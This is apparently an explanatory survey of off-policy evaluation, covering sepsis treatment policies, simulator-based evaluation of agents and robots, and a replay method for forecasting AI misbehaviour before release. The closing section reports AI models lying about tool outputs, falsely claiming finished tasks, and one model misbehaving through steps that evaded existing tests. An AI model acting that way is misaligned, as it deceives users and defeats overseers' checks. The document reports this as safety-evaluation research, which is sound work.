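The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains it in more detail. The team learned the policy from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients at each step into 750 states, or groups with similar measurements. They sorted doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, starting with none, which makes 25 possible actions. A policy's score rose by 100 points for a patient who survived for 90 days and fell by 100 for one who died. The team estimated from the records how often each action moved patients from one state to another, then calculated which action in each state would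 lead to the highest expected score.

The team used weighted importance sampling to estimate the policy's value on patients whose records were not used to learn it. The estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' treatment decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended low doses of vasopressors for more patients. In a second database, from many American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

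### When giving no drugs looks best

Jeter and three co-authors challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019). They built their own version of the policy using data from 5,366 patients in the same database. In most repetitions of their analysis, a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors.

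For example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. Doctors never give drugs to half of the mildly ill, and 95% of the mildly ill survive with or without drugs. At each of ten decisions, doctors give a severely ill patient drugs with probability 1/2, so only about 0.1% of the severely ill never get drugs. Of the severely ill, 60% survive if they get drugs at least once and 20% if they never do.

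| Policy | Method | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own | True value | 88% |
| Never give drugs | True value | 80% |
| Never give drugs | Weighted importance sampling | 95% |
| Never give drugs | Plain importance sampling | 76% |

In the last two rows, the log contains no severely ill patient who went without drugs, which has an 82% chance of happening. Only 400 patients then match the policy, all of them mildly ill and each with a weight of 2. Weighted importance sampling divides by their total weight of 800, which amounts to assuming that the missing severely ill patients would do as well as the mildly ill. Plain importance sampling divides by 1,000, which amounts to assuming that the missing patients all die. The only sign of this problem in the data is that the weights average 0.8 instead of 1.

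A log of a million patients would contain about 200 severely ill people who never got drugs, enough to bring the estimate close to 80%. But if the records did not show who was severely ill, the estimate would stay near 95% however large the log became.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients get aggressive treatment, and many die. With no data on what happens without treatment, the algorithm mistakenly concluded that minimal treatment, which doctors rarely or never try for these patients, might be better.

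### The reply to the critics

Komorowski and colleagues accepted the explanation for the no-drug policy. Its estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, so they considered it meaningless to compare that estimate with the others. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. They argued that a strong bias towards healthy patients would have led it to recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This argument concerns what the policy recommends, but the bias arises when an analyst evaluates the policy. Patients whose doctors happened to match the AI Clinician's recommendations at every step may be unusual, whatever those recommendations were.

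In one of the reply's two checks, the team's model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47% across 2.5 million simulated stays, compared with 22.5% in the records. These simulations followed the doctors' policy, so they are weak evidence about what would happen under a different one.

In the other check, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reasonable overlap for one decision, but the average stay lasted 14 steps. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, only about one 14-step stay in 16,000 would match it throughout.

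Some of the complaints in the reply were fair. Jeter and co-authors used a different model and included only patients who received both kinds of drug, so their results could not show whether the original findings were reproducible. Komorowski and colleagues also described their system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and said it needed prospective testing.

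### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team, had already counted how many patients such an evaluation actually uses. They used 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database, again with 750 states and 25 actions. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest. They compared four estimators: importance sampling with a separate weight for each step, the doubly robust estimator, and a weighted version of each.

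A policy's true value had to lie between −100 and 100. The two unweighted estimators often gave answers many orders of magnitude outside this range. An outcome model on its own was much steadier but far too optimistic, with values of 50 to 70 for the learned policy. The doctors' value was about 30, and 50 would already mean that nobody died. (The scoring discounts later rewards, so 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in about half the usual time.)

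The weighted estimators gave believable values but led to different conclusions. The weighted doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors'. Weighted importance sampling, which uses no outcome model, showed no such advantage and seemed to favour giving no treatment. Gottesman and colleagues point out that the doubly robust estimator inherits some of the outcome model's optimistic bias.

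The number of matching patients explains why the estimates were so poor.

| Patients in the test data | Number | Average stay in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treated as the learned policy recommends throughout | 25 | 3.7 |
| Given the doctors' most common action at every step | 167 | 6 |

The 25 patients stayed in intensive care for about 15 hours, compared with an average of more than two days. This undermines the AI Clinician team's defence, because a policy that was learned in much the same way and did recommend drugs still got its score from a few unusual patients. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choices matched only 4% of stays.

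Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that mortality is lowest where doses agree with the recommendation. They drew the same graph for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Both graphs showed the same U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the three policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses will appear to save lives. Komorowski and colleagues later acknowledged that their graph also averaged the differences over a stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

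The learned policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. In *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of input data, time step, reward and random seed could each significantly change a learned sepsis policy. The estimators are too imprecise to show which of the conflicting policies, if any, is optimal.

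Gottesman and colleagues recommended studying policies close to what doctors already do and policies that give several actions some probability. Both kinds of policy increase the number of patients who contribute to an estimate, for the same reason that a stochastic intervention is easier to evaluate than a fixed rule.

### Random doses that beat the doctors

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) called for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for dynamic treatment regimes. They compared ten policies using nine measures, 13 groups of sepsis patients, three definitions of reward and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four policies came from reinforcement learning and one from training a model to imitate doctors. The other five were deliberately naive, such as random doses or the maximum dose for everyone.

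The table shows some of their results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score hospitals use to detect when a patient is getting worse. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
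| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The doctors' actual average was −4.39. According to weighted importance sampling, random doses would improve on the doctors and on two of the three trained models in the table. According to the doubly robust estimator, every policy would beat the doctors easily, and maximum doses for everyone would rank second among all ten. The deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning method, has the best score in both columns, but its agreement with the doctors' choices was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

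Hospital records don't include the probabilities with which doctors choose treatments, so analysts must estimate them. Importance weights depend most on the smallest of these probabilities, which Luo and colleagues found had the largest errors. A standard method of correcting the probabilities made the most extreme weights even larger. The outcome models also had large errors under two of the three rewards, so doubly robust estimation could not reliably compensate for the errors in the probabilities.

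Luo and colleagues still see promise in reinforcement learning for particular groups of patients. In one group, whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 against the doctors' −3.41. But random doses also beat the doctors in that group, scoring −3.14. When random doses appear to beat trained doctors, the most likely explanation is a faulty evaluation, so the Q-learning result is hard to trust. The paper's most practical recommendation is to include naive policies, such as random dosing, in every evaluation.

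### A rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study known as OVISS, reduced the problem to one yes-or-no decision. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and doctors first give a vasopressor called norepinephrine. They may then add a second, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has settled when they should. OVISS used reinforcement learning to find a rule for this decision, with data on 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The team learned the rule from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on 628 others there and 10,217 elsewhere.

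| In the 227 hospitals outside the California group | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's estimated score, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. The score combines deaths with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of shock, so a 31-point gain can't be converted into a number of lives saved. Because vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, a rule could also gain points by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin. The rule's estimated score was still better than the doctors' when the team scored deaths alone. Among the 628 held-out patients in California, the estimated gain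 on the combined score was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients outside California, but doctors started the drug in the recommended hour for only 338 of them. The records therefore contain few direct examples of doctors following the rule's main recommendation.

A separate analysis compared the doctors' actions with the rule hour by hour. After adjustment for the recorded differences between patients, agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis uses far more of the data, because a patient's care can agree with the rule in some hours and not in others. But it doesn't estimate the value of following the rule throughout, and it depends heavily on the absence of hidden causes.

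### Why agreement with a rule can be confounded

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which uses the same Boston records, acknowledges that doctors probably used unrecorded information when choosing treatments. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) also reports a clinically significant confounder in the treatments that support blood pressure and circulation. For example, doctors might withhold vasopressin from a dying patient because they and the family have chosen comfort care, and the database may not record that choice.

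A few such patients could produce a result like that of OVISS. Suppose vasopressin has no effect, the rule recommends it for all of 1,000 patients, and doctors give it to 310. Among the other 690 patients, 50 are receiving comfort care and all 50 die. Everyone else has a 40% risk of death. Mortality is then 40% among patients whose care agreed with the rule and 44% among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 0.84.

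Kalimouttou and colleagues mention other possible hidden causes. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Early vasopressin may also be a sign of close monitoring, which could save lives by itself. Bias could also make agreement with the rule look less beneficial than it is, if doctors add vasopressin early when a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest.

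The team calculated an E-value of 1.46, meaning that a hidden cause that made both death and disagreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole association. By the same formula, a hidden cause that made both about 1.27 times as likely could bring the upper end of the confidence interval to 1, and both thresholds are modest in intensive care.

Two further checks looked for associations that should not exist. The first found that agreement with the rule did not predict whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. This is little reassurance, because a hidden cause such as comfort care makes death more likely in both. The second found no link between mortality and a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). The team treated this as a rule that should have no effect. But the learned rule also gives vasopressin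 early to most patients, so if early vasopressin saved lives in general, one might expect this simple rule to show some benefit too.

The main association was also sensitive to choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. When they gave future rewards less weight, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The results justify studying earlier vasopressin, but they do not establish that the rule would reduce deaths.

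*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* proposes checking learned policies with a "counterfactual clinical audit", which alters a patient's recorded condition in a controlled way and compares the policy's response with clinical guidelines. For example, a sensible policy should not withdraw vasopressors simply because blood pressure has fallen further. Such an audit can expose a dangerous policy without estimating its value, but passing it is no evidence that the policy would do better than doctors.

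### The length of a time step

Most sepsis studies copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, which can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. They gave 100 points for survival and none for death, so a policy's score is an estimated survival rate. The doctors scored 94.09. The table shows policies that they learned and tested with the same step length, using about 2,750 stays for testing.

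| Step | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | 306 |

Shorter time steps track the patient's condition more closely, but they add decisions, which leaves less usable data. These sample sizes would have been even smaller if Sun and Tang had not blended each policy with 10% of the doctors' estimated behaviour and capped the largest weights. They conclude that policies with one- and two-hour steps performed best overall, but the differences are small and all four intervals include the doctors' score.

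In Sun and Tang's search for good policies, candidates with very small effective sample sizes had estimated survival rates close to 100%, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose. Choosing by the highest estimate alone would therefore tend to select the policy with the least evidence behind it. To avoid this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, though they had to set the threshold by judgement.

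### From records to trials

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) presents a policy designed so that it can be evaluated from hospital records. The system uses a language model to help choose treatments, and at each decision it balances staying close to the doctors' recorded choices against seeking better outcomes. An explicit formula gives the probability of each treatment, so importance weights can be computed. The system writes its explanation only after choosing, so the wording cannot affect the treatment. This design addresses the enormous importance weights that arise with free text, but it does not address information missing from the records.

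*EHR-MPC* (2026) tests treatment plans on simulated patients as well as on records. It describes agreement between the two methods as stronger evidence than either alone, and lists prospective validation as a central open problem. OVISS did not test its rule prospectively either, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would first require randomised trials.

Existing trials have tested related clinical questions. Komorowski and colleagues cite one in which earlier vasopressors improved the control of shock, and another whose results tended to favour restricting fluids. Both are broadly consistent with the AI Clinician's advice. For vasopressin, Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the VASST trial, in which the drug may have helped patients with less severe shock, although the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak (P = 0.10). None of these trials assigned patients to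 a learned policy. Even a trial of early versus late vasopressin would test the OVISS rule only indirectly, because the rule chooses a different hour for each patient and gives some no vasopressin.

A direct test would randomise patients between care guided by the rule and usual care. Its result could differ even from a perfect estimate based on records, because doctors could reject the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients to estimate the value of following an AI system's recommendations. A hospital that installed such a system would introduce a different policy, in which doctors see the recommendation and then decide, and older records cannot show how they would respond to it.

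## Tests in simulated environments where the true answer is known

Nobody knows how many sepsis patients would have survived under the AI Clinician's policy, so researchers cannot check estimates of its value against the truth. They can do this in a simulated environment, such as a video game, where they first run a logging policy and keep the records. They then run the target policy thousands of times in the same environment, which gives its true value almost exactly. They give each estimation method only the records and compare its estimate with the true value. The shop's invented log allows the same check, because the new rule's true value, 81%, can be calculated from the probabilities behind the log.

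### Thirty-three methods in eight environments

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, used this design to build the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite. They compared 33 methods in eight environments, from a small graph with four decisions to the Atari racing game Enduro with 1,000 decisions. The true values came from 10,000 runs of each target policy.

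No method was consistently the best. The most successful, called MAGIC, blends doubly robust estimates with estimates from an outcome model. With fitted Q-evaluation as the outcome model, it came within 10% of the best result in 30% of the conditions, compared with 24% for fitted Q-evaluation alone.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Very long tasks | Importance sampling did badly, and weighting states instead of runs did much better |
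| Randomness in the environment, with little data | Outcome models often beat their doubly robust versions |
| Logs that omit part of the situation | Doubly robust methods clearly beat outcome models |
| Images as input | Simulators fitted to the logs were among the worst methods |
| Enduro | No outcome model or fitted simulator clearly beat the plain average of the logged outcomes |

Voloshin and colleagues compared how task length and the difference between policies affect the accuracy of estimates. They started with a short task and two similar policies, then either lengthened the task or made the policies less similar, until the largest possible importance weight was the same in both cases. The estimates became about 10 times less accurate with the longer task and about 100 times less accurate with the less similar policies. A small change to an agent's behaviour may therefore be easier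 to evaluate over a long task than a large change over a short one.

The suite tests methods under favourable conditions, with overlap in the logs and no hidden cause influencing the actions. Voloshin and colleagues list missing coverage and confounding as subjects for later benchmarks. They also suggest dialogue as a realistic test of medium length.

### A simulator learned from an agent's logs

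Fitted simulators did poorly in the Caltech suite because they must predict everything the environment does next, and small errors build up over a run. Interest in them has returned for language-model agents, because the importance weights for these agents are too large to be useful. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, from June 2026, presents a fitted simulator called ADWM.

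ADWM encodes each observation, such as a web page, as 64 numbers. It learns from the logged runs which observations tend to follow a given history and action. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators, so it starts with random noise and removes it in 50 steps to produce numbers that represent a plausible next observation.

To evaluate a new agent, ADWM starts from a real opening observation in the logs. An adapter converts the 64 numbers into eight artificial tokens that the agent's language model can read. The agent chooses an action, ADWM generates the next observation, and the two steps repeat. The run ends when ADWM predicts that the task is over, or after 30 steps. The estimate is the average predicted score, usually over 32 runs.

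This procedure needs no importance weights because the new agent makes every decision itself. It computes the g-formula by simulation, with the agent supplying the action probabilities and the diffusion model supplying the probabilities of new information. A longer task adds steps to simulate but no ratios to multiply, and the analyst doesn't need to know the logging policy's probabilities.

ADWM departs from the g-formula in one respect. It draws the next observation o from a distribution proportional to

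P(o | h, a) × C(o),

where C(o) is larger if the logged runs tended to continue from o as the new agent would. The paper presents this factor as a correction towards the new agent. But the agent already chooses the actions, and the environment's response to an action should not depend on which policy chose it.

For example, in the shop's log, 70% of customers are calm and 30% are frustrated after the clarifying question. The logging policy treated 90% of the calm customers and 50% of the frustrated ones as the new rule would, so the factor changes the proportions to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Frustrated customers then make up 19% of the simulated population, and the estimated value is 84% instead of 81%, the same error as averaging only the matching conversations. The paper's proof that the full-strength version exactly recovers the target policy omits the logging policy's probabilities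 at one step, so the proof does not hold in general. ADWM applies the factor at no more than half strength, which would reduce the bias. Removing the factor made the rankings slightly worse in one environment and severely worse in another.

### Correct rankings with wrong values

The experiments used four text environments: answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). ADWM learned each environment from 256 to 744 logged runs. The target agents were language models with further training, and none had produced any of the logs. Replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each agent's actions with random ones gave policies of varying quality. Their true scores came from 64 to 128 runs per policy in the actual environments.

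ADWM's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true scores over six comparisons, and the correlation never fell below 0.67. A rank correlation is 1 if the order is exactly right and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Weighted importance sampling averaged 0.48, fitted Q-evaluation 0.10, doubly robust estimation −0.15 and plain importance sampling −0.61. Doubly robust estimation once produced a value of about 6 × 10^20 for a score that cannot exceed 1.

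However, the other methods were unlikely to do well in this comparison. The logging agents always chose their most probable action, so the logs lacked overlap and the importance weights were only approximations. The version of fitted Q-evaluation tested assumed that the agent would take the action with the highest estimated value, even when the agent would have chosen a different one.

The ranking test is also easy to pass. In five of the six comparisons, the policies differed only in their share of random actions, so any estimate that falls as randomness rises does well. The paper reports that a standard version of fitted Q-evaluation scored about 0.9 everywhere for this reason, and the researchers modified it to remove the advantage. The sixth comparison, with ten policies built from two HotpotQA agents, is more informative. ADWM's correlation there was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.23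 to 1.00). ADWM's rankings could also be unstable. For one ALFWorld agent, correlations ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds.

The estimated scores themselves were far from the truth. The table gives them out of 100.

| Environment | Success rate in the logs | New agent, true | New agent, estimated | Random actions, true | Random actions, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 12.5 | 16.5 | 50.8 | 6.5 | 36.4 |
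| ScienceWorld | 11.7 | 14.1 | 58.9 | 1.6 | 47.8 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 3.5 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 5.8 | 25.0 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| WebShop | 5.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 | 3.2 | 45.8 |

Every estimate is too high by at least about 30 points. Using the old agent's score as the estimate for the new agent would have been more accurate in every row. In ALFWorld, "random actions" is the same policy in both rows and never succeeds, yet its estimated score is 54 with one set of logs and 78 with the other. The second ALFWorld agent scores 25 points higher than random, but the estimated difference is 1.4 points.

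Part of the inflation may come from counting each successful run five times in training. According to the appendix, the method also appears to score a simulated run by its similarity to the closest match in a bank of successful runs, which would not give a success rate. The paper acknowledges that its correlations measure how well the method ranks agents, not how accurate its values are. A shop could perhaps use such a method to decide which agents to test first, but not to predict how many problems an agent would solve.

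### Robot policies in generated video

Robotics has gone further with learned simulators because physical trials are slow and need supervision. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 2, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given series of movements. The robot's policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, which the simulator uses to continue the video. People watch the eight-second video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

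The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then tested the best version after changing the background, adding distracting toys or replacing the object the robot had to handle. Predicted and real success rates under these changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, and the few ranking errors involved conditions with similar real success rates. When the object was new, every policy did badly and the simulator could hardly distinguish between them. In some videos, objects appeared from nowhere.

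The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, and it did the same with real props. The simulator doesn't need to be as accurate for this as for estimating a policy's value, because a reproducible failure is useful even if the simulator's failure rate is wrong.

Later work reports higher correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reached 0.88, and *ProWorld* (2026) reached 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, but its simulator replayed the movements each policy had made in the real trial and had to predict only their results. A policy that has never run must choose its movements from generated images. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) warns that accurate replay alone does not show that a simulator can evaluate policies.

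A harder test, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. It compared seven learned simulators with a conventional physics simulator, which supplied the true success rates. The correlation between simulated and true success rates was calculated across five policies within each task, then averaged over 20 tasks. The best learned simulator reached 0.60 and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26, while repeating the runs in the physics simulator gave 0.94. A correlation that pools several tasks can be high because the simulator predicts lower success rates on harder tasks. Calculating it within each task removes that advantage and is closer to what a company needs, which is to choose between policies for a given job.

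### Extrapolation in place of overlap

A learned simulator predicts an outcome even for actions that never occur in the log. If the shop's agent has never made a large refund, the simulator will still generate a customer's reply to one. That reply is an extrapolation, so the lack of overlap still affects the evaluation through the simulator's predictions.

A simulator's errors are likely to be largest where the new policy differs from the old one. Suppose a simulator makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of steps when the agent takes familiar actions and in 2% when it takes unfamiliar ones. Over 30 steps, 14% of the old agent's runs would contain such a mistake, compared with 45% of the new agent's. The simulator could therefore reproduce the old agent's success rate well and still be useless for comparing the two agents.

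Zhang and colleagues measured how well simulators predict the effect of a small change to a scene. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's true success rate differed sharply. The simulators underestimated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. Any imperfect predictor would tend to do this on pairs chosen for their large differences, but the simulators also often got the direction wrong. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the true success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

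A simulator can also show an agent succeeding with actions that would fail in reality. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested for this in text environments by replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real environment.

| Simulator for ALFWorld | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when the simulated actions are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
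| Trained simulator | 93% | 88% | 85% |

The first simulator let the agent complete tasks in ways that the real environment does not allow, even though its 97% success rate was slightly closer to the real 93% than the second simulator's 88%. Errors can cancel out in robotics too. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), an earlier simulator, Ctrl-World, showed success in 26 runs that actually failed, about a quarter of its predicted successes. Its overall success rate was only 5.4 points too high because it also showed failure in runs that actually succeeded.

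One cause of inflated success rates is training data that consists mainly of successes, from which a simulator may learn that every grasp succeeds. *ProWorld* reduced the inflation by adding failed attempts to the training data. But more varied data does not always help. In *PlayWorld*, recordings of people playing freely with the robot gave the worst predictions, perhaps because the recordings did not resemble what the policies do.

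An analyst can often detect poor overlap from the importance weights, but simulated runs give no comparable warning. Checking the simulator's predictions on held-out logged runs is not enough, because those runs come from the old policy. The ADWM paper found no consistent relation between such prediction errors and the accuracy of the value estimates.

A learned simulator also inherits any confounding in the logs it was trained on. The earlier log of phone calls doesn't record the callers' anger, so a simulator trained on it would reproduce the misleading 50% success rate for takeovers.

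### From simulated customers to real ones

Recovering the true value in a simulator shows that an estimator can work when its assumptions hold. The simulator's designer can guarantee overlap and record every cause of the agent's actions, but a company's logs may lack overlap and omit some of those causes. Failure in a simulator is more informative, because an estimator that is inaccurate under these conditions is unlikely to be accurate on messier data.

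The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) observes that results from simulated environments are only as reliable as the simulator. This applies even to a perfect estimate of an agent's value with simulated customers. In their τ-bench experiment, Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely 31 simulated customers resembled people, combining conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against each other. More capable language models were not reliably better at playing customers.

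Differences in writing between simulated customers and people matter more for some outcomes than others. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. For the best simulator, GPT-4o, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 17.2 points. So a simulated customer can write quite differently from a person and still give roughly the right success rate. Simulated customers' ratings are less reliable. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were too high by 18% of the scale, so a company that defines success as customer satisfaction would overestimate the agent's performance.

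An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A simulator that is accurate for one shop's customers could therefore be inaccurate for another's.

A company that has replaced its agent before can partly test a simulator by training it only on conversations from before the change, using it to predict the later agent's success rate, and comparing the prediction with the actual rate. A close match would support using the simulator for changes of a similar size, but would be weak evidence about an agent that behaves very differently from both earlier ones.

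## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

Simulated customers are imperfect substitutes for people, but a company that already runs a chatbot has millions of messages from real customers. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to use them called "deployment simulation". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay old conversations through a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. They check whether a single reply contains a particular fault, such as a lie about a tool's output, which is a narrower test than whether the agent solves the customer's problem.

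### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is serving ChatGPT's users and OpenAI is preparing to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the prefix, meaning everything up to and including that message, and deletes the rest. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. For each kind on the list, the team uses a grader, a language model with fixed instructions that checks whether the last reply in a conversation contains that misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same grader on replies from real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the two rates.

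Using the same grader before and after the release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both periods, the forecast could match the later measurement perfectly while both are half the true rate.

### The old policy writes the history and the new one writes a single reply

The method has a simple causal reading. Let g(h) be the probability that the new model's reply to prefix h contains the fault. The two rates are

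forecast = Σ D_old(h) × g(h)

actual rate = Σ D_new(h) × g(h),

where D_old(h) is how common the prefix is in the old model's conversations and D_new(h) is how common it will be in the new model's. In terms of the g-formula, the old policy makes every decision except the last, and the new policy makes only that one. This is a stochastic intervention at a single turn.

The forecast needs no importance weights, because the new model writes the reply. The grader can score a reply as soon as it exists, so nobody has to observe what the user would have done next. This method would not work for an outcome such as "problem solved", because the log doesn't contain the customer's response to the new reply.

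Hidden causes are also less of a concern than in ordinary logs, because two models can answer exactly the same prefixes.

The forecast leaves out the new model's influence on the conversation before the chosen message. In the shop's log, 40% of customers are frustrated by the time the agent makes its second decision, because the old agent asked only half of all customers the clarifying question. Suppose the new agent writes a dismissive reply to 5% of frustrated customers and 1% of calm ones. Replaying the log gives a rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. But the new agent asks everyone the question, which leaves only 30% frustrated, so its actual rate would be 2.2%.

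Replaying a single reply also cannot reveal a fault that builds up over several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked for long periods and misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Williams and colleagues, who call their method a single-turn approximation, found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

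### A guarantee that is too weak for rare events

The error from using old prefixes has a mathematical limit. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prefixes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Because g(h) always lies between 0 and 1,

|forecast − actual rate| ≤ TV(D_old, D_new).

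In the shop's example, the error is 0.4 percentage points. The distance is 50 points because half of the old prefixes lack the clarifying question, and the new agent would never produce prefixes without it. The error is within the limit, but the limit is more than a hundred times larger.

The limit is useless for rare faults. If the forecast is 2 per 100,000 and the distance between the two sets of prefixes is only 1%, the actual rate could be as high as 1,002 per 100,000. The distance is likely to be much greater in practice. A new model would almost never have written the old model's earlier replies word for word, so the two sets of prefixes hardly overlap beyond the first message.

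A stronger assumption gives a more useful limit. Suppose conversations can be sorted into kinds, and the new model is equally likely to commit the fault in every conversation of the same kind. If no kind becomes more than twice as common after the release, the actual rate is at most twice the forecast. Nobody can check this assumption before the release, so the evidence for the method has to come from comparing forecasts with actual outcomes.

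### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of three earlier models. They included only conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use to improve its models, and they removed identifying details automatically. They excluded conversations from enterprise accounts, software made by outside developers, and the coding agent Codex, as well as any conversation with an attached file.

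The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The team registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed as it was under GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
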